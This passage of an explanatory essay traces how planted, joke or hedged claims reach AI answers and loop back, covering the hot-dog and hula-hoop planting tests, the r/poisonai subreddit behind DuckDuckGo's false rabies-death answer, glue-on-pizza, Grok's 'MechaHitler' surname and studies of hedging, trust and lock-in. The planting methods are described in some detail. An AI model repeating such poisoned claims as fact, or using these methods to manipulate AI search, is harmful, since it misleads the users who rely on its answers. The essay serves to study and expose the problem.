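The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication, when *Nature* asked about it. Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who let AI tools compile their references and don't read them, according to aicentral. If a chatbot suggested this reference, its answer went into a published paper and from there back into pages that models read. But the authors could also have found the preprint with an ordinary search, and the paper doesn't show how they found it.

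Osmanovic Thunström also told Scientific American that the citation made language models treat the condition as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, given how much source type and repetition influenced models in Schuster and colleagues' tests. But she did not describe any comparison of answers from before and after the paper appeared.

People then distorted the story of the hoax. A thread that spread widely in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. aicentral traces the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

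### A hot-dog-eating champion

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, planted a claim in February 2026 after a search-marketing expert told him how easy it was. He wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Some of the other contestants were invented, and the rest were real reporters who had agreed to take part. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

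Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain's article contained no hedge, so his test is mainly evidence of how quickly AI systems can pick up a claim. It also supports Reddit's allegation that a new post can reach AI search within hours.

Almost nobody had ever searched for the article's subject, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so the article had little competition. A guess about an obscure phone also has little competition. A system can avoid the problem by declining to answer when it finds only one weak source, but chatbots had largely stopped doing this by 2025, according to an audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard (Euronews, 2025).

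In the same audit, 40% of ChatGPT's answers contained a falsehood, compared with 17% of Gemini's and 10% of Claude's. Gemini did fairly well on false claims in general but still named Germain as a champion. Companies have since replaced the audited models, and one journalist's test is a small sample. Still, a model's good score on well-known falsehoods may be a poor guide to its answers on topics with almost no coverage.

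Germain planted a second article, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. Kendra Pierre-Louis, who interviewed him for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, searched for the topic during the recording. The AI Overview stated that several officers had gained attention for hula-hooping at work, then gave invented names for officers in Portland and Miami. The phrase "gained attention" makes one man's web page sound like wide public interest, much as "some users report" makes one forum post sound like several.

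Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI system she tested still named Germain. He thinks his claim had more support by then, because the BBC had published his account of the test and several blogs had covered it. The BBC article explained that his contest was invented but also repeated the details, so if Germain is right, it helped the false answer persist.

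Companies plant claims like this to make money. Germain cited a study of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the answers drew on a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

### Jokes that became answers

In late June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. In this story, Vance had bitten Trump on purpose because the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had advised that rabies could give people superpowers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* links the answer to r/poisonai, a new subreddit whose members post falsehoods to mislead AI systems.

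The subreddit's description calls it a source of "Accurate, Verified and Trusted information", which makes claims that its author knows to be false sound more certain. People who see the name r/poisonai get the joke, but a search tool that returns only a passage of text could easily omit the name.

Search Assist always links to one or two sources, as DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages. In this case, one link went to a fake news article and the other to an ABC News report that did not mention Trump and was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies.

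As with the April Fool's article about microscopic bees, people wrote the false story of Trump's death and the AI system retrieved it. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, partly attributes the answer to hallucination. DuckDuckGo regards the episode as deliberate manipulation. When NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) raised other errors two months later, the company replied that it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them "continuously". User flagging can remove a rabies story quickly, but users are much less likely to flag an answer that sounds reasonable.

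Google had a similar problem when it launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. A user whose cheese kept sliding off a pizza got advice to mix non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice came from a Reddit joke from 11 years earlier. The joke was deadpan, with a precise quantity and no sign of doubt, so a reader had to know that nobody cooks with glue to recognize it as a joke. Google later said it had limited the use of satire, and of user-generated content in answers where it could mislead people.

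Press coverage of the glue answer then became a source itself. Notopoulos made a pizza with glue, ate it and wrote about it for Business Insider. In June 2024, The Verge reported that Google's AI was citing her article to people who asked how much glue to add. The advice had gone from a forum to an AI answer, then to a news article, and then into a new AI answer. Notopoulos had not tried to fool anyone this time, but she had more effect than she did with the Paris contest.

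### A chatbot that found its own meme

xAI's explanation of an error in July 2025 describes an even shorter loop. Early that month the company's chatbot, Grok, had posted messages on the social network X in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Users shared them widely. Days later, some people who asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname received the answer "Hitler". xAI explained that Grok has no surname, so the model searched the web for one and found the meme. The company changed Grok's instructions to prevent this.

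The loop took about a week and needed no retraining. It started with a model's output, so it shows how a model's answer can return but not how a person's guess becomes an answer. The question made the error more likely because it asked for a surname, which assumes that there is one. A user who asks "Why does the update drain the battery?" similarly encourages a model to accept that the update drains it.

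Grok's answers are unusually easy to recycle because many are public posts, whereas a user has to copy a private ChatGPT answer before anyone else can read it. When Grok wrongly labelled a Metropolitan Police video of a protest as fake, the claim drew two million views, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*.

### Pages written by models

A false claim can also pass between models without any user posting an answer, because some websites publish model-written text directly. The Independent reports about 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many with little or no human oversight.

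Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a Washington Post investigation found that voter guides from chatbots included fictional races, misidentified candidates and incorrect congressional districts. Some of the chatbots had repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026). In these cases, one model's text became another model's source. To establish the full loop, someone would also have to show that the websites took their errors from earlier chatbot answers.

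In 2025, Perplexity reported a Google search update called "Perspective", which Google had never released. Like "bixonimania", the invented name is easy to trace. The earliest page that uses the name would show whether a person or a model invented it, and later pages would show whether Perplexity's answer spread to other websites. A mistake about a real candidate's district is harder to trace because two models can make it independently.

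### Wrong captions and breaking news

None of the cases so far started with a sincere guess. Mislabelled videos come closer to this, because many people who share a video with the wrong place or date probably believe what they write. People also rarely hedge in a caption, even when they are guessing.

Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes a video that went viral as footage of asylum seekers arriving in Dover but appears to show a beach in Goa, India. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had already debunked the claim when it ran a still from the video through Google Lens, which identifies pictures. The AI overview described "a group of people gathered on Dover Beach" and added that it was a pebble beach on the coast of England. That detail is true of Dover and makes the false caption more convincing.

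The problem can be worse during breaking news, when there may be nothing reliable to retrieve. After a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon in November 2025, users shared AI-generated pictures of it. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) records that Grok told users one picture "appears to be a genuine photo". Google Lens went further and falsely presented the same picture as a still from a report by the BBC, which most British readers would trust, and linked to a real BBC article about the attack.

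Full Fact (2026) later asked several chatbots about false claims and fake pictures that it was about to correct. Some answers matched a plausible wrong caption, as when Grok and ChatGPT gave Tel Aviv as the location of a fire in Glasgow. Other wrong answers did not. Grok described a community event in Blackburn as a city council meeting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Handforth Parish Council meeting of December 2020, a video of which went viral. An answer that repeats a false caption may have come from a post, while a wrong answer that differs from the caption probably came from the model, which may have guessed from a familiar kind of scene.

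One error was hedged, much like "some users report". According to Full Fact's summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the commentator Katie Hopkins "was reported to have" confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

These tests provide only limited evidence about hedges because most of the errors in them concern pictures and videos. A chatbot can misjudge a picture from its appearance, without having read any post about it.

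### Whether corrections reach the answers

Full Fact put its questions to the chatbots before and after publishing its own articles on the claims. Its list of mistakes has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards, five of which are errors that continued. The table compares the models that were wrong about four of these claims.

| False claim | Wrong before the correction | Wrong afterwards |
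| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission is real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Footage of a march in September 2025 shows one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok, ChatGPT | Grok |
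| An AI-generated video of a cost of living protest is real | Grok | Grok |

Even on these persistent claims, wrong answers fell from 12 to five. In the fifth error that continued, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. The only new error came from Grok. Before Full Fact's article, it had falsely attributed a remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Afterwards, it denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

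The fall probably overstates the effect of the corrections, because chatbots don't give the same answer every time. Suppose a model gets a question wrong on 40% of attempts. If testers pick out the wrong answers and ask again, 60% of the errors will disappear without any correction. Other organisations may have debunked the same claims, and companies may have updated their models. A fair test would also measure how many errors disappeared for similar false claims that nobody had corrected.

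Full Fact's other project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, gives a better idea of this day-to-day variation. Staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, and on some of the more sensitive political questions no model repeated the central falsehood. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several left out necessary caveats, such as that a rule applied in only one part of the United Kingdom.

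NewsGuard's audits also suggest that corrections help once there are enough of them. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that many chatbots cited widely available debunks in July 2025. A month earlier, fast-moving news had outpaced the fact-checks that chatbots could find. NPR tested chatbots on foreign propaganda with NewsGuard in August 2026, and its headline verdict was that they did "surprisingly well".

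All of these tests used claims important enough for professional fact-checkers to investigate. Full Fact is unlikely to investigate whether an update drains a particular phone's battery. The phone's maker might publish a denial, or another owner might reply in the same thread, but either would help only if a search tool returned it along with the original guess.

### Which claims came back

In few of the cases is there evidence that a model's answer, or text based on it, influenced a later answer.

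| Case | Sign of doubt in the first text | Time until an answer repeated it | Did the answer feed a later one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bixonimania | "This entire paper is made up", in a preprint | Under two months | Possibly, through a journal paper |
| Hot-dog champion | None | Under 24 hours | Possibly, through the BBC's report |
| Trump and rabies | Only the subreddit's name and purpose | Unclear | No evidence |
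| Glue on pizza | Only the absurdity of the advice | 11 years | Yes, through a news article |
| Grok's surname | None | About a week | Yes, through posts on X |

The glue and Grok cases are the two clear loops. In both, people shared the answer online because it was ridiculous, and a search tool then found what they had written. An ordinary wrong answer would have to get back to the web less publicly, such as through a user pasting it into a forum reply, which is much harder for an outsider to notice.

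The delays also measure different things. Germain checked for his claim as soon as he had planted it, so 24 hours is close to the time a system needed to find the page. The glue joke took 11 years to appear in an answer mostly because AI Overviews did not exist until 2024. Old posts can therefore become answers years after they were written, whenever a company launches a new product.

No one can trace a sincere, hedged guess from a forum to a firm chatbot answer in any of these cases. Bixonimania is the closest example of a qualifier being lost, but its author was not guessing, and the text the chatbots used may not have included her disclaimer. The lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that chatbots seldom turn guesses into firm answers, because journalists reported these answers for being strange or dangerous. They would probably not report an answer that wrongly blames an update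 for a flat battery.

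## What users do with the answers, and the mathematics of the full loop

People are presumably more likely to repeat an AI answer they believe, and how much they believe it depends partly on how confident it sounds.

### How wording affects belief

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

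Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one higher about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers 75–78% of the time, so the models contained useful information about reliability that did not reach the readers.

In the second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). Readers' confidence rose with each step in certainty. Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident in answers with only a statement of certainty. The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A paragraph on how updates can affect batteries in general might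 therefore make the claim about one phone more believable without adding any evidence about that phone.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on its opening phrase. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, so each one probably rests on about 25 judgements. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

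Readers interpret a hedge as a range of probabilities. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, native speakers of seven languages gave the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase could express, and the English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to the least certain phrases, while Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. These differences are tentative because there were only seven to ten people per language, but a hedge may change in strength even when a translation keeps it.

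People may not notice mild hedges. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, people rated the chatbots as confident whether the wording was firm or tentative. One tentative answer was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", followed by advice to rest and drink water. The "just" and the plain advice probably outweighed the "probably", which would explain why this result differs from Steyvers's, where the answers opened with explicit doubt. People were sometimes less willing to follow the advice than their ratings of its confidence would suggest, for example when a child had a high fever.

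### Whether hedges stop people from accepting only the wrong answers

A hedge is of little use if it makes people distrust everything equally. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot. In two of these three groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

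First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

| Group and type of answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
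| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

In the first-person group, hedging lowered users' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 when the AI was wrong. The general hedge was a much worse tradeoff, lowering accuracy by 12 points when the AI was right and raising it by 15 when the AI was wrong. Kim and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. Even with the first-person hedge, people given a wrong answer did worse than people with no AI.

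The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers to reject. They probably helped because they led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

When people can't check an AI's answers, it needs to hedge on the ones likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one. Viewers had to judge from the AI's message whether it had picked the right piece. With the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages described the piece precisely and hedged on wrong moves, viewers accepted only 36% of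 wrong moves but still accepted 74% of right ones.

The researchers had placed those hedges themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. When they instead based the hedges on the AI's own uncertainty, which flagged errors barely better than chance, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions.

Poelitz and colleagues also summarise Kim and colleagues' earlier medical study as finding that hedges reduced acceptance "without improving accuracy". That holds only within the first-person group, where accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones. Accuracy clearly improved in the study's main comparison, which was between groups. The summary omits half of the result, as citations in Greenberg's network often did.

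Displays of uncertainty can also backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers and showed the AI's uncertainty in one of three ways:

- **One score for the whole answer** had no significant effect on agreement with the AI.
- **A score for each step of the argument** left agreement unchanged, but the share of answers for which people clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%.
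- **Coloured highlights on individual words** raised agreement from 67% to 73%.

None of the three made people more accurate. The highlights showed the probability the model gave each word, which isn't the probability that a claim is true. The scores for each step may have looked so thorough that people felt no need to check. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that, in cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at recognising wrong answers but no better at answering the questions, because they didn't know enough to find the right answers themselves.

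When a forum user writes "not sure, but I think", they know how little they observed, so their hedge may be a better sign that a claim is doubtful than one a model generates. If a model repeats the claim without the hedge, the reader loses a reason to search further.

### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience which systems to believe. The questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, were hard enough that students got 47% of them right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants first answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who argued for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending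 on the group. The fifth was used to measure how much participants had come to rely on the adviser.

| | AI adviser that had always been right | AI adviser that had always been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| People did not learn the correct answer | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two advisers when people received no feedback. People tended to start with high trust and lose it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They also trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% versus 65% in the fourth experiment).

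Unlike ordinary search products, the AI had instructions to persuade, so the rates may not apply to AI search. Feedback probably matters there too. Someone who skips an update because they read in an AI answer that it drains batteries never finds out whether it would have drained theirs. Someone who has already installed it may see the battery run down for another reason and take that as confirmation.

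### From reading an answer to posting it

Much less is known about how often readers then post the answer. On X, people can ask Grok to settle a dispute within the thread. The cases of its surname and the police video show that its public answers can spread widely and even return to the model. But we know about these cases only because someone noticed them, so they can't show what share of Grok's answers other users repeat, or how often those answers contained a guess.

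Estimates of how much of Reddit is AI-written would be weak evidence too, even if the detectors were good. As an invented example, suppose that models wrote 5% of posts, and that a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 3% of human posts. It would flag 6.9% of all posts, and humans would have written about 42% of those. The estimate also wouldn't distinguish a spam account advertising a product from a phone owner pasting in a chatbot's reply.

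A detector would also miss AI answers that people restate in their own words. People who believe an answer may be the most likely to restate it this way, since they have no reason to mention where it came from.

Graeber and colleagues' experiment with spoken forecasts is probably the best guide to what happens to a hedge when users repeat an AI's answer. Most retellings in that experiment left out how reliable the forecast was. A more direct test would be to show people an AI answer with or without a hedge, invite them to reply to a forum question on the subject, and count the hedges in their replies. The test should also record how many people choose not to reply, because requiring everyone to post would exaggerate how often users pass on AI answers.

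Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, give a theoretical reason to expect many people to leave an AI's wording alone. In their mathematical model, a user can accept the AI's default text, spend effort steering it towards what they want, or do the work without AI. Users whose preferences are close to average accept the default, because correcting a small mismatch isn't worth the effort. A user who considers the difference trivial has no reason to put an "I think" back into an answer about a battery, even though doing so is easy.

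### How a user counts one belief twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed mathematical account of the whole loop. It argues that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people as if they were independent information, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. "Lock-in" here means that one belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, even if it is false.

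Suppose a phone owner estimates that an update shortens battery life by 20%, based on one day's measurement. A model learns this figure from her. She later asks the model, gets "20%" back, and takes this as a second measurement. Her estimate hasn't changed, but she now thinks she has twice as much evidence for it. If the model learns her belief again, it picks up the doubled confidence too.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random errors that are right on average. The amount of evidence behind a belief is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate. When a person consults a source, they combine the two beliefs by Bayes' theorem:

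new precision = own precision + w × source's precision

The new estimate is the average of the two estimates, weighted by the two terms on the right. The number w is how much the person trusts the source. At 0 they ignore it, at 1 they accept its stated precision in full, and at 0.5 they count half of that precision.

This calculation is wrong here because the source reports only its combined belief, and nobody can tell how much of that belief came from the person asking. It would be correct if the source had its own evidence.

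### The trust matrix and the threshold

A trust matrix lists every w in the group. For one AI model and three users, it looks like this:

| | in the AI | in user 1 | in user 2 | in user 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust of the AI | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| Trust of user 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust of user 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust of user 3 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ1 is how strongly the AI learns from each user, and λ2 is how much each user trusts the AI. The other entries are zero because the users don't talk to each other.

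Now let the group have N members, so that there are N − 1 users, and let each user start with one unit of evidence. The AI takes in λ1 units from every user, or (N − 1)λ1 in total. When a user consults it, they count λ2 times that amount. Each unit of evidence has therefore come back as

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

units. If this number is below 1, the echo fades with every round trip. If it is above 1, the echo grows. Qiu and colleagues prove the general version with the spectral radius of the trust matrix, which measures how much repeated multiplication by the matrix eventually stretches a set of numbers. For this matrix it is the square root of the expression above, so both cross 1 at the same point.

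The main example has one AI and 100 users, so the threshold for lock-in is 100 × λ1 × λ2 = 1. If the two trust values are equal, each must exceed 0.1 for lock-in. Only their product matters, so if the AI trusts users at 0.05, lock-in requires users to trust the AI at more than 0.2.

| Both trust values | Echo of one unit after 1 round trip | After 2 | After 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
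| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Each user keeps making one new measurement per step, but in the last row the old evidence quadruples with every round trip. The first few measurements, including any errors, soon outweigh all later ones, so the group grows more certain of a value that new evidence can't shift.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching the exact truth is 100% at or below the threshold and zero above it. (The theorem as printed uses the symbol for a user's private estimate, which always approaches the truth, but it must mean the estimate users hold after consulting the AI.) They also ran 15 simulations at each of three settings. The group converged on the truth at 0.9, moved towards it but was overconfident at 1.0, and settled on a false value in every run at 1.1.

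### How far the theorem applies

In this theorem, "false" means not exactly right. With 100 users making independent errors, even the first measurements average out quite well. Under Qiu and colleagues' equations, if both trust values are 0.2 and only the users take measurements, the final value typically misses the truth by about 6% of a single measurement's typical error. For most purposes the group would have the right answer but be far too confident in it.

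The miss is about ten times as large if all the users make the same error at the same time, as they might after reading the same forum post. Lock-in is therefore much more serious for guesses with a shared origin than for independent observations, although the proof does not assume a shared origin.

The theorem also assumes that nobody discounts evidence because it originally came from themselves or from each other. Giving a source a low trust value means treating it as noisy, which reduces the echo but doesn't remove it. Users can't subtract their own contribution from an AI's answer, because the answer blends everyone's contributions. Developers remove duplicate documents before training, which should reduce the echo from pasted copies but wouldn't remove claims that have been reworded.

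If the AI adds up its users' confidence, the threshold for lock-in falls as the group grows. With a million users and equal trust values, anything above 0.001 would be enough. If the AI averages their confidence instead, λ1 shrinks to 1/(N − 1) and the condition for lock-in becomes λ2 > 1, so users would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. Nobody has measured λ1 or λ2 for a real product, and it isn't obvious how anyone would, because training doesn't add up precisions.

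Qiu and colleagues point out that fact-checking also works against lock-in. In their model, though, it would have to lower trust, because adding evidence isn't enough. Users already have a steady supply of independent measurements, and when trust is above the threshold, these make no difference in the end. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that fact-checking can lower trust, since people relied much less on an always-wrong adviser when they had feedback. If trust falls below the threshold, the old echoes start to fade and new evidence outweighs them, which ends the lock-in.

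### A simulation with 100 agents

The theorem is about a single number, while people express beliefs in words. Qiu and colleagues therefore simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model. Each agent started with an opinion taken from a Reddit forum called r/ChangeMyView, on one of four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulation then repeated three steps:

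1. An "authority", played by the same model, reads the opinions of all 100 agents and writes a combined statement.
2. Each agent consults the authority, which it believes to be an expert.
3. Each agent revises its opinion, according to how much trust its instructions tell it to have.

In another model, each opinion was a number from 0 to 1, with the two extreme positions at either end. On each of the four subjects, the opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two opposed camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all of them were near 0.9. Repeated runs gave similar results.

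Some agents reversed their opinions and some became more moderate. One first blamed Donald Trump's lies for making public debate stupider, then said more mildly that debate had worsened "mainly due to societal, political, and media factors". How often agents softened their views this way depended on the language model. Convergence can therefore remove strong wording as well as hedges, even though Qiu and colleagues report that confidence rose overall.

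The agents were almost bound to converge, because they received no new evidence, could not talk to each other, and had instructions that fixed how much they trusted an authority with no knowledge of its own. The topics are also matters of opinion, so the simulation can't show a group settling on something false. It shows that a loop of this kind can produce agreement when every participant is a model, much as in the communities of models that Liu simulated, but people might be more stubborn or might stop asking questions.

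### The test on real ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over a year. They reasoned that if the loop exists, the variety of ideas in people's messages should fall over time, and should fall faster whenever a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

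They had a language model extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the ends of the branches. To measure variety, they took pairs of concepts from people's messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and B is the number in that branch, then

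diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

If the only branch that every pair of concepts shares is the whole tree, T/B is 1 and diversity is 1. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of a thousand concepts, diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion, about 2.5% of the total.

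Over time, the diversity of moral and political concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model. Both changes were statistically significant. When the researchers included concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but this would not easily explain the difference on moral and political subjects. People may also have been discovering new uses for the models. Among those who used the site least, diversity rose with use, though people who found the answers dull may have left.

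The results for new versions fit the hypothesis better. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes with data. Other measures of diversity mostly matched this for two of the changes, but not for the third, a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where one measure pointed upwards. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for language, conversation length and other differences. All six measures showed a fall in diversity after new versions, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

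Abrupt changes are useful evidence because most other influences change gradually. But a new version also changes what a model can do, and people may narrow their questions to whatever it does best. The data can't separate that narrowing from the effect of training on earlier users' beliefs, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage.

The measure also covers only what people write about, not whether they are right or how sure they are. If a thousand people first asked whether an update drains the battery and later stated that it does, the concepts would be the same and diversity would not change. WildChat therefore doesn't show what happens to a single guess. At most, it suggests that people's messages respond to the models they use.

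### When people share a bias

Random error is enough to start lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model, but people often err in the same direction. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) tested the effect of such shared errors in experiments with people. In one task, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and chose "sad" slightly too often. An AI trained on those judgements chose it more often still, and new participants who saw the AI's answers became more biased themselves.

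Here the AI exaggerates an existing tendency, whereas in the lock-in model it returns people's beliefs to them with extra weight. In both cases, people treat the AI as more independent than it is. Jones and colleagues found that people trust AI advisers more than human ones, which suggests that a bias may also pass more easily from an AI than from another person.

Glickman and Sharot's evidence is stronger than a simulation because people made the judgements, and stronger than WildChat because the researchers controlled what participants saw. But Qiu and colleagues object that simple choices about images are unlike ordinary use of a chatbot. Participants also had to pick one of two answers, so a hesitant "sad" and a certain one looked the same in the training data. Forum posts can express doubt, but if a model drops the hedges, the two situations become more alike.

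### People who leave the loop

In the lock-in model, every user keeps consulting the AI. Castro and colleagues let users stop, which changes the outcome. Their users differ in their preferences rather than their beliefs, and in each round the AI learns from the texts users wrote with its help in the previous round. Because many users accept something close to the default, the texts vary less than the preferences do. The next AI learns from this narrower range, which makes it harder to steer towards anything unusual, so the next texts are even more alike. This is similar to model collapse, but it happens even if the AI learns perfectly.

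If everyone has to use the AI and preferences lie within a limited range, all the texts become identical after a finite number of rounds. If people can work without it, variety never falls below a fixed level. The users with the most unusual preferences stop using the AI first and write for themselves, and their texts enter the next round of training. In simulations, variety then recovers for a while, which draws people back to the AI, and the cycle starts again.

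Castro and colleagues did not test this on real users, and preferences, unlike factual claims, can't be true or false. Still, the people who opt out play the same role as the fresh, hedged posts in the earlier ten-text example. A phone owner who ignores the AI answer and writes "mine was fine after the update, but I've only had it a week" adds a new observation and a new hedge. Owners who find the AI's answer good enough either post nothing new or repeat the answer.
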